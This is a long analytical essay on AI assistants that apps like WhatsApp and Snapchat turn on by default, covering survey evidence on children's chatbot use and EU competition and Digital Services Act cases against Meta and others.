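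Defaults also influence choices because people treat the preset as a reference point. They judge other options as gains or losses compared with it, and losses weigh more heavily. For embedded assistants, the reference point probably depends on when someone joined. A person who has used WhatsApp for ten years remembers it without Meta AI and sees the assistant's button as an intrusion. A 13-year-old who opened an account this year has never known the app without the assistant and might experience its removal as a loss. If so, the default affects children more strongly than the adults who complain about it, though this is conjecture.

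Jachimowicz and colleagues tested these explanations by having two trained raters judge how strongly each study's design would have triggered each one. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo, but the effort of changing them made no clear difference. They urge caution about the result on effort because few of the studies made opting out very difficult, as companies sometimes do.

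If the finding holds for AI features, an easy off switch would help people who already know they don't want the assistant but would change little for everyone else. Many children would take the default as advice and leave the assistant on. An off switch is still worth having, but the default setting would matter more.

### My AI in 2023

The most direct evidence on children's use of an embedded assistant comes from Ofcom's *Online Nation 2023 Report* (2023). In June and July 2023, two to three months after Snap gave My AI to every account, the research firm CHILDWISE asked British 7- to 17-year-olds who go online whether they had used any of four AI tools. My AI was the most used, at 51%, followed by ChatGPT at 24%, with the image generators DALL-E and Midjourney far behind. Ofcom suggested that My AI probably led because children could reach it through their existing Snapchat accounts.

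| Group surveyed in 2023 | Had used My AI | Had used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| All aged 7 to 17 | 51% | 24% |
| Aged 7 to 12 | 30% | 19% |
| Aged 13 to 17 | 72% | 29% |
| Boys aged 13 to 17 | 68% | 41% |
| Girls aged 13 to 17 | 75% | 17% |
| Internet users aged 16 and over | 15% | 23% |

The last row comes from a separate Ofcom poll in June 2023.

The difference between teenage girls and boys is the best evidence in the table that placement matters. Boys were more than twice as likely as girls to have used ChatGPT, which they had to seek out, but girls were slightly more likely to have used My AI. Putting a chatbot in the chat list seems to have reached many girls who had not sought one out. Another possible explanation is that Snapchat had more girls among its users.

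My AI also appeared in adults' chat lists, yet more adults had used ChatGPT than My AI, presumably because fewer adults use Snapchat. This limits the argument, since an assistant that is on by default reaches only the people who open the app.

The 51% may be too high. When Ofcom surveyed children aged 8 to 17 in November and December 2025, only half mentioned using Snapchat, up from the spring, according to the Lisbon Council's *Percentage of 8-17-Year-Olds Recalled Use of Services in United Kingdom*, which reproduces the data. For the 51% to be right, nearly every child on Snapchat would have had to try My AI within three months, unless the app was much more popular with children in 2023. Some children may have answered yes after only seeing the chatbot, or after using it on a friend's phone, as one girl in *Children's Media Lives* did with ChatGPT.

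CHILDWISE also found that a third of 7- to 17-year-olds had used My AI in the past month and 16% had used ChatGPT, in each case about two-thirds of those who had ever tried it. But My AI had been free for so short a time that a child who tried it only once had a good chance of having done so in the past month. The similar proportions are therefore weak evidence that children who were given a chatbot by default kept using it as much as those who sought one out.

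### What children report now

More children use AI now, but the later surveys don't measure quite the same thing as the earlier ones. Ofcom's *Children and Parents* (2025) found that 50% of British 8- to 17-year-olds who go online had used AI tools in 2024, up from 46% a year earlier. Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (May 2026) put the figure at 56%, and at 66% among those aged 16 and 17.

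The newest British figure, from Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (24 November 2026), is much higher. According to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September, and 81% of the children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the same 81% for 11- to 17-year-olds only, compared with 64% of adults. If Telecompaper is right, the share for 8- to 17-year-olds is probably lower.

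Ofcom asked about "AI" in the survey that found 56% and about chatbots in the one that found 81%, so the rise is not evidence of a trend. The narrower question produced the higher figure, perhaps because some children do not think of a chatbot inside Snapchat or Google as AI unless prompted.

Use in the United States looks similar. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 by its parent body, Common Sense Media. About 65% had used AI in their free time, and the share among teenagers was 77%. Use rose from 36% of 9-year-olds to 73% of 13-year-olds, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

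These headline figures combine chatbots that children sought out with ones that were already in their apps. ChatGPT was the most popular chatbot in the American survey, which counts against the strongest version of the argument about defaults. Many children will seek out a separate app if they find it useful. Homework is an obvious reason, since in the November survey 53% of the British children who used chatbots used them for schoolwork.

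*Children's Media Lives* shows how hard it can be to separate the two routes. Between November 2025 and January 2026, researchers interviewed 17 British children at home, in interviews that typically lasted two to four hours. Most of the children also kept media diaries and recorded their screens. Most of the 17 rarely chose consciously between AI tools and treated My AI, Gemini and ChatGPT as more or less interchangeable. School was a third route, since teachers had told some of the children to use ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini.

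Amira, who was 15, used ChatGPT for homework but asked My AI, the chatbot in her chat list, about a sore throat and stomach pains, because "I don't want to die or anything". She had come to use My AI for personal questions. Her case doesn't show how other teenagers use chatbots, but a survey that counted only homework help would miss this kind of use.

When children have to seek out an app, parents also have a chance to refuse it. When 10-year-old Billy's friends began using Talkie, a chatbot app, his mother did not let him download it, but his stepfather introduced him to ChatGPT. Parents who allow Snapchat are not prompted to make a similar decision about My AI, and few ever open the parental controls.

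### Seeing, trying and regular use

"Use" in these surveys can mean anything from asking one question to using AI every day. In the American survey, 77% of teenagers had tried AI and 47% used it at least weekly, but only 11% of those who had used it said they enjoyed it a lot. The gap between use and enjoyment was wider than for any other kind of screen media in the survey. Defaults could produce this pattern by getting teenagers to use something they do not especially like, but teenagers using AI for homework could also produce it.

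In a British survey reported by Telecompaper, 35% of the children who used chatbots did so daily, and 9% used them for company or someone to talk to. If 81% of the children surveyed had used a chatbot, these figures equal about 28% and 7% of all the children in the survey.

Surveys rarely measure how many people see an AI assistant, as opposed to using one. Microsoft's search engine Bing gives a rough idea of the gap. In May 2023, three months after Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, 46% of British adults online visited the site, but in June only 11% of internet users aged 16 and over had used Bing Chat. Most people who saw the chatbot, or could have, evidently did not use it.

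An invented example shows why this distinction matters. Suppose a messaging app with a million teenage users is adding an assistant. If the app made each of them choose, with no answer preset, 400,000 would accept the assistant and 600,000 would decline. But most of them never look through the settings. If the assistant were off by default, only 150,000 of the 400,000 would find the setting and turn it on. If it were on by default, only 100,000 of the 600,000 would turn it off.

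Suppose also that people who turn the assistant on are more interested in it than people who find it already on. Of the 150,000 who turned it on, 90% try it, and 60% of those who try it become weekly users. Of the 900,000 who left it on, 50% try it, and 30% of those who try it become weekly users. If there were no off switch, 10% of the 100,000 people who would have used one would open the assistant once by mistake.

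| Design | See the assistant | Try it | Use it weekly | Have it but would have declined | Lack it but would have accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off until the user turns it on | 150,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 0 | 250,000 |
| On, with an off switch | 900,000 | 450,000 | 135,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| On, with no off switch | 1,000,000 | 460,000 | 135,000 | 600,000 | 0 |

The default determines whether 750,000 people see the assistant, although their preferences are the same in every row. When the assistant starts on, six times as many people see it, but only about 3.3 times as many try it and 1.7 times as many use it weekly. Organ donation defaults followed a similar pattern, with a very large effect on registration and a modest one on transplants.

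How much the default matters therefore depends on the complaint. Screen clutter depends on how many people see the assistant, and the amount of text sent to the company by mistake depends on how many try it. Harm from bad advice in long conversations, such as the ones about suicide that Common Sense tested, depends mostly on regular use. The company could argue that the 54,000 extra weekly users had discovered something useful, and that would be true of some of them.

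Johnson and Goldstein warned that every default misclassifies some people. Here the opt-in design leaves out 250,000 people who would have accepted, while the default-on design includes 500,000 who would have declined. Adding the off switch gives 100,000 people what they want and, on these assumptions, does not reduce the company's weekly users.

The default effect in the invented figures is unusually large. If the app asked everyone and only preselected the answer, the 27-point average from the meta-analysis would be a better guide. With 400,000 accepting under opt-in, about 670,000 would then have the assistant under opt-out. A setting buried in a menu probably has a larger effect, because most people never see the question.

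### A trial that could isolate the default

Survey figures cannot supply the real numbers for this table. My AI's lead in 2023 could have come from its place in the chat list, Snapchat's popularity with teenagers, or the novelty of a chatbot that had arrived only weeks before. Age also complicates any comparison, because older children use more of everything online. If Snap had left the chatbot out, a child who used My AI might have used ChatGPT instead. In that case, the default changed which company's chatbot the child used, but not whether the child talked to an AI.

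A company could settle most of this with a randomised trial that assigns new teenage accounts to three groups. The assistant would start switched off for one group and switched on, with a working off switch, for another. The third group would have to choose when they first opened the app. All three groups would need access to the same assistant, because a comparison with people who could not get it would measure the effect of having an assistant as well as the effect of the default.

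Researchers would then record how many people in each group saw the assistant, sent it a first message, and still wrote to it weekly after six months, when most of the novelty should have worn off. They would also need to ask a sample about other chatbots to learn whether the assistant had created new use or replaced ChatGPT. They would have to compare everyone in each group, including people who never used the assistant, because comparing only its users would bring back the self-selection the trial is meant to remove.

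The trial would not need to be large. With 1,000 accounts in each group, and weekly use of 8.1% and 13.5% as in the example, the margin of error on the difference would be just under three percentage points. However, if one member of a group chat has the assistant and shares its answers, the others are affected too. The company could reduce this problem by assigning each school or town to a single group, but that would require many more accounts.

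A company unwilling to keep the assistant switched off for anyone permanently could release it to regions in random order and use those still waiting as a comparison group. Snap's two-stage release of My AI does not provide such a comparison, because the paying subscribers who got it first are hardly typical of Snapchat's users. If Meta randomly chose the WhatsApp accounts that are still waiting for the blue circle, it already has a comparison group. If it chose them by country or phone model, the comparison would have the same weakness as the one between Denmark and Austria.

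## Competition law and the bundling of assistants

Competition authorities have had to judge how much Meta AI's place in WhatsApp matters without a trial like that. In July 2025, four months after the assistant reached WhatsApp in Europe, Italy's authority accused Meta of "imposing" it on users. No other competition case has come as close to the complaint that users cannot turn the assistant off. By June 2026 the Italian case had closed, and the European Commission had instead ordered Meta to let rival chatbots back into WhatsApp free of charge.

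### How courts identify tying

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans companies from abusing a dominant position. One form of abuse is tying, in which a dominant company supplies one product only together with a separate one. The standard test comes from a 2007 judgment on Microsoft, which had built Windows Media Player into Windows. The EU's General Court required two separate products, dominance in the market for the first, and no way for customers to get the first without the second. The arrangement also had to be likely to shut out competitors, which lawyers call foreclosure. A company that meets all these conditions can still avoid liability by showing an objective justification, such as a technical need or a benefit that outweighs the harm.

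Microsoft argued that Media Player cost nothing extra, that nobody had to use it, and that people could install a different player. The court replied that tying does not require a company to force anyone to use the second product. This weakens WhatsApp's defence that Meta AI is "entirely optional". Even if that is true, WhatsApp may still meet this part of the test for tying, because people cannot get the app without the assistant.

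The remedy in that case was a version of Windows without Media Player. Microsoft charged the same for it as for the full version, and hardly anyone bought it.

In 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly because phone makers that wanted its app store also had to install Google Search and Chrome. Google argued that people could easily download rival apps. The Commission relied on status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, which helps explain the default effect. It found that in 2016 Google handled more than 95% of searches on Android phones, which came with its search app, but less than 25% on Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing. People who bought Windows phones may already have preferred Microsoft's products, but that can hardly explain a gap of 70 percentage points. The General Court accepted the reasoning on pre-installation in 2022 but slightly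 reduced the fine.

The closest precedent for the WhatsApp case is the Commission's November 2024 decision to fine Meta almost €800 million for tying Marketplace, its classified-advertising service, to Facebook. The Commission objected that Facebook users came across Marketplace "whether they want it or not". Meta said it would appeal.

### The Italian complaint about the button

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, opened its case on 22 July 2025 and inspected the offices of Meta's Italian subsidiary a week later. In its opening decision, the AGCM (2025) examined most of the conditions for tying. It found that WhatsApp and Meta AI were separate products because people use WhatsApp to talk to each other and Meta AI to get answers, and because Meta had begun to offer the assistant on its own website. It considered Meta dominant in messaging because about 90% of Italians used WhatsApp every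 month, compared with 47% for Telegram, the largest competitor.

The AGCM also noted that users could not remove the Meta AI icon or the prompt in the search bar. They could add ChatGPT as a contact, but Meta AI stayed on the main screen.

On foreclosure, the Italian competition authority (AGCM) argued that Meta had turned WhatsApp's users, about 37 million of them in Italy, into potential users of Meta AI almost instantly. The assistant would remember what people told it and give them more useful answers over time, so they would have less and less reason to try another. In *The Italian Competition Authority launches investigation into Meta* (2025), AGCM complained that Meta had added the assistant "without any prior request from users". This is close to an objection about consent, but the authority had to prove harm to competitors.

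Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, a legal blog commentary, called the integration "a fairly clear cut abuse of dominance case". The first three conditions look easy to meet, but foreclosure is harder, and Meta could use the AGCM's own figures to contest it. In November 2025, between 500,000 and a million Italians a day used Meta AI in WhatsApp, which is at most 3% of the 37 million. That was more than the 50,000 to 500,000 who used ChatGPT there, but ChatGPT also has its own app and website.

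Eight months after Meta made the assistant visible to nearly everyone, few people were using it on any given day. Meta could cite this as evidence that it had not shut out any competitors. The AGCM could answer that the law requires it to show only likely effects, and that a small lead can grow quickly in a new market.

### From the button to the ban

On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms for the tools that businesses use to message customers on WhatsApp, banning companies whose main product there was a general-purpose AI assistant. The ban applied immediately to newcomers, while assistants already on WhatsApp, including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity, had until 15 January 2026 to leave.

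Meta's ban affected smaller companies most. Luzia, a Spanish assistant, started on WhatsApp and Telegram in April 2023 and had no app of its own until January 2024. According to its owner, its payments to Meta for using WhatsApp rose from about $5,000 a month to more than $1 million in little over a year. Meta made the messages Luzia had been paying for free in November 2024 and announced the ban less than a year later.

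On 25 November 2025 the AGCM extended its case to the ban and proposed emergency measures that would suspend the new terms and stop Meta from making Meta AI more prominent in WhatsApp to its rivals' disadvantage. Since July, Meta had added more ways to reach the assistant, including an "Ask" button in the search bar. The AGCM (2025) cited status quo bias as a reason for urgency, arguing that if Meta AI were the only assistant in WhatsApp during the case, people would get used to it and might not switch even after a later ruling.

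The interim order of 22 December adopted only the first measure. Meta had argued that WhatsApp's systems could not handle rival chatbots, but the AGCM (2025) found no evidence of this. The rivals' messages made up less than 1% of the roughly 150 billion that people exchange on WhatsApp each day. The authority considered suspending the ban enough for the time being, and left the further integration of Meta AI to its final ruling, which it never made. Meta has since launched or tested several more features for the assistant in WhatsApp, some of which the second measure might have blocked.

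The AGCM probably gave priority to the ban partly because the law had become much more favourable to that kind of complaint. Wolters Kluwer's *The Roman Holiday of Denial of Access* traces the change to a February 2025 judgment on Android Auto, Google's software for using a phone through a car's screen. Previously, a company that wanted access to a dominant rival's infrastructure generally had to show that it could not do without it. The EU's highest court decided that this condition does not apply if the dominant company built the platform for others to use. In that case, it is enough to show that access would make the other company's product more attractive to consumers. WhatsApp fits this description well, since Meta had encouraged developers to bring chatbots to it.

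The change of theory from tying to refused access matters to people who don't want an assistant. An off switch would at least partly answer a tying complaint, which is about getting WhatsApp without Meta AI. Meta can satisfy a complaint about refused access by letting ChatGPT or Luzia into WhatsApp, without changing its own assistant.

### The Commission's order

The Commission opened its own investigation on 4 December 2025, covering the European Economic Area except Italy. It sent Meta formal objections in February 2026. On 4 March Meta readmitted rival assistants but charged them a fee. The Commission decided in April that the fee had much the same effect as the ban, and extended its case to Italy.

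The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) announced the resulting order on 9 June. Meta had five working days to give rival general-purpose assistants the same access to its business tools as before 15 October 2025, without charge, and must maintain that access until the Commission reaches a final decision. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, set an outer limit of June 2029. If Meta disobeys, it risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover, plus daily penalties.

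Teresa Ribera, who runs EU competition policy, called such interim orders rare. The Commission had issued only one before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. To issue one, it must show that there appears to be an abuse and that waiting would risk serious and irreparable damage, but it does not yet have to prove the abuse. It was concerned that the market for assistants could tip towards one company before the investigation ended.

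The Commission published its full reasoning on 20 October 2026. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified keeping them out, and that the new fees gave them meaningful access.

Meta objected that the order let "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, according to ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). The company called this "regulatory overreach" at the expense of the European companies that pay, and said it would appeal. An appeal does not by itself suspend a Commission order.

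The objection has some force, because OpenAI can afford to pay and half of the complainants to the Commission were American AI companies. But since November 2024 Meta had let every business reply to customers' messages for free, expressly including businesses that used AI. The Commission was therefore restoring a price that Meta had chosen, and small companies such as Luzia probably needed free replies more than OpenAI did.

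### Whether the complaint about the button survives

The AGCM closed its case in June, and the news came out the day before the Commission's order. When the Commission opens a case, national authorities lose the power to apply Article 102 to the same conduct. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta* reports that the AGCM believed it had lost that power over all the conduct it had been investigating, including the pre-installed button and the ban on rivals.

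The Commission probably never took up the button. Its June announcement describes only the ban and the fee, and it titled the case "Exclusion of AI competitors from WhatsApp". The AGCM wrote in December 2025 that the Commission was investigating the same conduct as the AGCM's own November extension, which was about the ban. The summary of the reasoning published in October mentions nothing else either. However, the Commission said in June that it was still investigating "all parts of the case", without listing them, so it may yet examine pre-installation.

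The AGCM probably dropped the complaint about the button because the Commission had taken over, but the Commission seems to have taken over only the complaint about rivals. If so, no competition authority in Europe is now examining whether Meta may put an assistant in WhatsApp that people cannot remove. The AGCM had set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for its whole case, so without the transfer Italians could have expected an answer within weeks, whereas the Commission has no legal deadline.

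### Rules that offer a choice of assistant

The EU's Digital Markets Act places fixed duties on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, and has applied to the first of them since March 2024. The Commission therefore doesn't have to prove an abuse each time, as it does under Article 102. The Act covers WhatsApp.

Article 6(3) of the Act requires gatekeepers to let people easily uninstall apps and change default settings that steer them towards the gatekeeper's own services. The duty to allow uninstalling covers apps on an operating system, such as Android or Windows, so it lets people delete WhatsApp from a phone but gives them no right to delete one feature inside WhatsApp. Gatekeepers may also keep apps that are essential to the operating system or the device. Article 6(3) requires gatekeepers to offer users a choice of virtual assistants too, but only if the Commission has listed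 the gatekeeper's own assistant, and it listed none when it named the first gatekeepers in 2023.

Other parts of the Act apply more directly to Meta AI. Article 6(6) stops gatekeepers from using technical restrictions to limit people's ability to switch between services. The Wolters Kluwer post on the Android Auto judgment argues that this would cover the ban on rival chatbots. Article 5(2) prohibits combining personal data from different services without the user's consent. The post suggests that Meta could breach this by using WhatsApp conversations to refine Meta AI, if the assistant counts as a separate service. Enforcing Article 5(2) would limit what Meta does with the conversations but leave the button in place.

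The Commission took its largest step on assistants under the Act on 16 July 2026, when it decided that Google must give rival AI services the same access to Android features as its own services have. Bologa (2026), in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI*, explains that the decision covers 11 features. Google must open six of them, including access to the microphone, camera and screen content, to any app. The other five, such as operating apps by simulating taps and typing, may be subject to certification. Google has to publish draft terms by 1 February 2027. According to Sood (2026), in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*, users must also be able to summon their preferred assistant by voice within 12 months of the decision.

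Google has challenged the decision in the General Court. It warns that scammers could exploit a provision that lets users exempt a service from certification on their own phone. Bologa, who supports opening Android, proposes that independent experts test whether the safeguards withstand such abuse. Bologa also points out that users can understand why an assistant requests access to the screen but be unable to judge whether it will keep the information safe. Users still have to give permission, but their screens usually show other people's messages too. Those people would be in much the same position as people who write to the owner of a laptop running Recall.

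Under proposals published by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on 23 September 2026, Google would have to show people a list of search services when they set up an Android phone or first open Chrome, and again every year. Stan (2026), in *UK regulator toughens Google choice screen proposals as AI assistants rise*, reports that the list would now include AI assistants that meet technical and security criteria. The CMA expects to decide by the end of the year.

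Google said in March that annual screens would annoy people, and suggested a permanent switch in the phone's settings instead. The evidence on defaults favours the CMA here, because few people would look for such a switch. But the screen only lets people choose a service, so someone who wants Google's search results without its AI summaries will still get the summaries after choosing Google. Publishers have fared better, since the CMA required Google in June to give them controls over its AI features in search.

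### Who gains from these remedies

The European Commission's order governs access to WhatsApp's business tools and leaves Meta AI alone, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026). Users who prefer ChatGPT can use it in WhatsApp again if OpenAI chooses to bring it back, but users who want no assistant still have Meta AI's blue circle in the app.

Ribera said the order would preserve people's choice of assistant "without that decision being made for them". That is true for Bruno, but Meta made the decision for Carla in March 2025, and the order does not change that. The Android decision and the British choice screen would not help her either, because neither applies inside WhatsApp.

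Carla's problem is easy to overlook in a competition case because an off switch would do little for Meta's rivals. Most people would probably leave the assistant on, as they do with most defaults, and Luzia would be no better off. A competition authority therefore has more reason to demand that Meta give Luzia access than to demand an off switch.

### Whether competition would produce an off switch

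Defenders of this approach could reply that Carla will benefit in the end. If enough people dislike built-in assistants, a company facing real competition will let them turn the assistant off, so protecting competition is better than regulating off switches. Mozilla added an off switch to Firefox soon after users began threatening to leave, which supports this argument.

The argument depends on which market becomes more competitive. The Commission is protecting competition between assistants, which pushes companies to make their assistants more visible. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, doubts that people will use several assistants for the same kind of activity, according to remarks to investors in April 2025 that the AGCM quotes. Meta also planned to spend at least a year building up users before concentrating on revenue. Both give Meta good reason to make its assistant as visible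 as possible. Its rivals want visibility too. According to an internal OpenAI document from June 2025, one reason for being on WhatsApp was to "counter Meta's distribution advantage" there. OpenAI would gain from a place beside Meta AI, but it would gain little if WhatsApp had no assistants at all.

Competition between messaging apps would help Carla more, but it is weak. If she moved to Telegram, she would probably find only about half of her contacts there, going by the AGCM's figures. She could use both apps, as many Italians evidently do, but she would still have WhatsApp and its button. Her best prospect may be Article 7 of the Digital Markets Act, which requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with other messaging services that ask. She could then pick an app without an assistant and keep writing to friends on WhatsApp, but the first services to connect, BirdyChat and Haiket, are little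 known, and her friends have to agree to receive messages from other services.

Competition law has produced an off switch before. In December 2009, to settle a second tying case, over Internet Explorer, Microsoft promised to let people in Europe turn the browser off in Windows. It also promised to show them a screen listing rival browsers, which benefited its competitors. Microsoft later left the screen out of a Windows update for 14 months, and the European Commission fined it €561 million. If the Commission takes up the complaint about Meta AI's button, it could ask Meta for both an off switch and a screen listing rival assistants.

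## Dark-pattern law and the Digital Services Act

Competition law offers little to someone who wants no AI assistant. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which sets out the duties of online services, protects users more directly. Article 25 bans dark patterns on online platforms, and Article 28 requires platforms to protect minors. In its July 2025 guidelines on Article 28, the European Commission told platforms that children should be able to turn off AI chatbots. But neither article covers private messaging, where Meta put the blue circle for Meta AI in WhatsApp.

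### What Article 25 prohibits

Article 25 has applied to all but the smallest platforms since February 2024. It forbids them to design, organise or operate their interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users, or that otherwise "materially distorts or impairs" their ability to make free and informed decisions. The term "dark patterns" appears only in recital 67, one of the act's explanatory paragraphs. The recital counts a design as a dark pattern if it distorts choices "either on purpose or in effect", so a regulator does not have to prove that a company meant to manipulate users.

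Article 25 names three practices on which the Commission may issue guidance: giving some choices more prominence than others, asking again after a user has decided, and making a service harder to leave than to join. The Commission does not seem to have issued any. Recital 67 also lists default settings that are "very difficult to change" and so unreasonably bias people's decisions. Deceptive Design's *Changes afoot in the European Union* classes such settings as "obstruction", but notes that only the articles of an EU law bind companies. A court can use a recital to interpret an article, but not to add a new ban to it.

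The same recital also helps the companies. Under it, regulators should not read the dark-pattern rules as stopping providers from offering "new or additional services" to their users, and Meta would describe Meta AI as such a service.

Article 25 also has an exclusion that may remove much of its effect. It does not apply to practices "covered by" the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's 2005 law against misleading and aggressive selling. Lawyers disagree about what "covered" means. If Facebook showed a daily pop-up urging people to try Meta AI, one reading is that the pop-up is a commercial practice, so only consumer law applies to it, whether or not it breaks that law. Article 25 would then protect hardly anyone except people who use a platform for work. On the other reading, Article 25 is excluded only if the pop-up breaches the directive or the GDPR, and otherwise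 the Commission could still act. The second reading better suits a law meant to protect consumers, though it is hard to think of a design that the directive allows and Article 25 bans.

### Private messages and public channels

Under the Act, an online platform stores information for its users and makes it available to the public, meaning a potentially unlimited number of people. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok qualify. Email and private messaging do not, because the sender chooses a limited number of recipients, but public groups and open channels can be covered. Article 25 applies only to online platforms, so it does not cover Gemini in Gmail, an email service, or Copilot in Word, a program for writing documents. If one app contains both kinds of service, the Act's rules apply only to the part they cover.

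WhatsApp is such an app. Its Channels feature lets organisations and celebrities post to anyone who follows them, and on 26 January 2026 the Commission designated WhatsApp a very large online platform because of it. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Channels had about 52 million. Articles 25 and 28 already applied to Channels. The designation added heavier duties, such as assessing the risks the service poses to society and paying for independent audits, and Meta had until mid-May to comply. The Commission said WhatsApp's private messaging remained outside the Act.

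The blue circle appears on the list of private chats, while Channels is under another tab. The rule on mixed services makes it hard to argue that WhatsApp is a single interface, even though the Act's definition of an interface includes whole mobile apps. The argument would be stronger if Meta put the assistant into Channels, for example to answer questions about posts there.

As a result, EU law on platform design protects a 14-year-old on Instagram but not on WhatsApp, even though the same company offers the same assistant in both apps.

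### Applying the article to the button

The argument over the button itself is easier to test on Facebook and Instagram, where the Act applies and Meta AI shares the search field.

Deception is hard to show because Meta AI carries its own name, and Beignon and colleagues conceded that people generally know when they are using AI. The search field is the exception, since someone who types a friend's name there and sends it to Meta AI by mistake has made a decision they did not intend, and the design contributed to it. A regulator could test this by giving people ordinary search tasks and counting how many end up in a conversation with the assistant. My AI could also be considered deceptive, at least for younger users, because it looks like a friend in the chat list.

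Manipulation is a vaguer charge because the Act does not define it. Repeated prompts to try the assistant could qualify, as could a pop-up that can only be dismissed with "maybe later", but a button that does nothing on its own probably could not.

The remaining ground is that the design impairs a free and informed decision, and the outcome depends on which decision that is. Meta has a good answer if it is whether to talk to the assistant, but critics mean whether to have it in the app at all. They can argue that if a default that is very difficult to change is a dark pattern, one that nobody can change must be worse. Meta could reply that a default is the starting position of a setting, and this feature has no setting. That is a poor defence morally, but it fits the wording of the article, which protects people's ability to make choices and does not list the choices a company must offer.

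If Meta is right about this, a company that hides an off switch deep in its menus runs a greater legal risk than one that never provides a switch. Similarly, the ACCC could sue Microsoft in Australia for hiding a cheaper plan only because that plan existed.

Even a regulator that overcame this would have to show that the distortion was material. Nobody seems to have published a trial that measures such distortion for an assistant in a social app.

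Finally, the exclusion would remove parts of the complaint from Article 25. The GDPR governs what Meta does with a message sent by mistake, and consumer law governs price rises, as in the Italian investigation of Copilot. This would leave Article 25 to cover mostly the loss of attention and screen space, the least serious of the harms.

A complaint under the consumer directive might have a better chance of success, because the directive covers any business that deals with consumers, including a messaging service. An authority would have to show that the design was likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" that they would not otherwise have taken. The Commission has interpreted this term to include decisions to keep using a service or to click on something. An authority could therefore build a case on accidental taps in WhatsApp's search bar, though none seems to have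 tried.

### Enforcement against X and Meta

On 5 December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, of €120 million, against X (formerly Twitter) for three breaches. According to EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*, €45 million was for the blue checkmark, under Article 25, and the rest was for failings over researchers' access to data and the public record of advertisements. Twitter had used the checkmark for accounts whose identity it had confirmed, but X sold it to anyone who paid, so users could easily mistake an impostor for the real person. According to Bellissens (2026), *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, the proceedings began on 18 December 2023. The Commission gave X 60 working days to propose a remedy for the checkmark.

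According to *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), a notice from UKE, the Polish communications regulator, the Act does not require platforms to verify their users. X was at fault for suggesting that it had done so. The case therefore supports action against companies that present an assistant as something else, but it does not support requiring them to provide a particular option.

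X has challenged the fine. heise's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists three cases filed on 16 February 2026, by X's companies, by xAI's holding company and by Elon Musk personally. There was no sign of a judgment by early December. The exclusion for consumer and data-protection law may come up, since critics say the Commission did not discuss it in the decision. Many of the people the checkmark misled were consumers.

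On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court applied Article 25 to a design closer to an embedded assistant. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom had brought a case against Meta about the feeds on Facebook and Instagram. Users could choose a feed that was not based on their profile, but the apps switched back to the profiled feed when users moved to another section or reopened the app. The court treated this as a prohibited dark pattern and ordered Meta to keep users' choices. Meta said it would appeal.

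By the same reasoning, a platform that let people dismiss an assistant and then restored it without asking would be in legal trouble. However, the court was protecting a choice that the Act had already created, because users of very large platforms have a right to a feed without profiling. The Commission's preliminary finding against Meta in October 2025 also concerned an existing right under the Act, since it alleged dark patterns in the forms for reporting illegal content. The Act does not give people a similar right to use a platform without a chatbot.

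The Commission has also used a different part of the Act against default-on features. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, including harm to minors and to people's well-being. In February 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its recommendation system. *TikTok under the DSA* (2026), a University of Luxembourg comment, argues that such choices "are not neutral technical features" and that the Act was always meant to cover design as well as content. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports that the Commission reached similar findings about those two platforms in July. Both companies can contest the findings before the Commission decides. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

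Users did not request autoplay and can ignore it fairly easily, so these cases show that the Commission will object to a feature that is formally optional. The Commission would need evidence of a serious risk to object to an AI assistant in the same way. The assistant's answers to teenagers about suicide would be better evidence than the position of its button.

Articles 34 and 35 also have an advantage in timing, because a very large platform must assess a new function before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on the risks they cover. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case over a rewards scheme that TikTok had launched in France and Spain without this assessment. TikTok suspended the scheme within days and later promised never to bring it back to the EU. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating whether X had assessed the risks of its built-in chatbot, Grok, after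 it produced sexualised images of real people. That is the nearest the Commission has come to a case about an embedded assistant under the Act, but it concerns the images and not whether users can remove Grok. The known cases against Meta do not seem to concern its assistant. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* reports another preliminary finding, about scam advertisements.

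### The guidelines on minors

Under Article 28, any online platform that minors can use must take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to protect their privacy, safety and security. *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) describes what the European Commission expects platforms to do for users under 18. The duty still applies to a platform that bans minors in its terms but lets them in.

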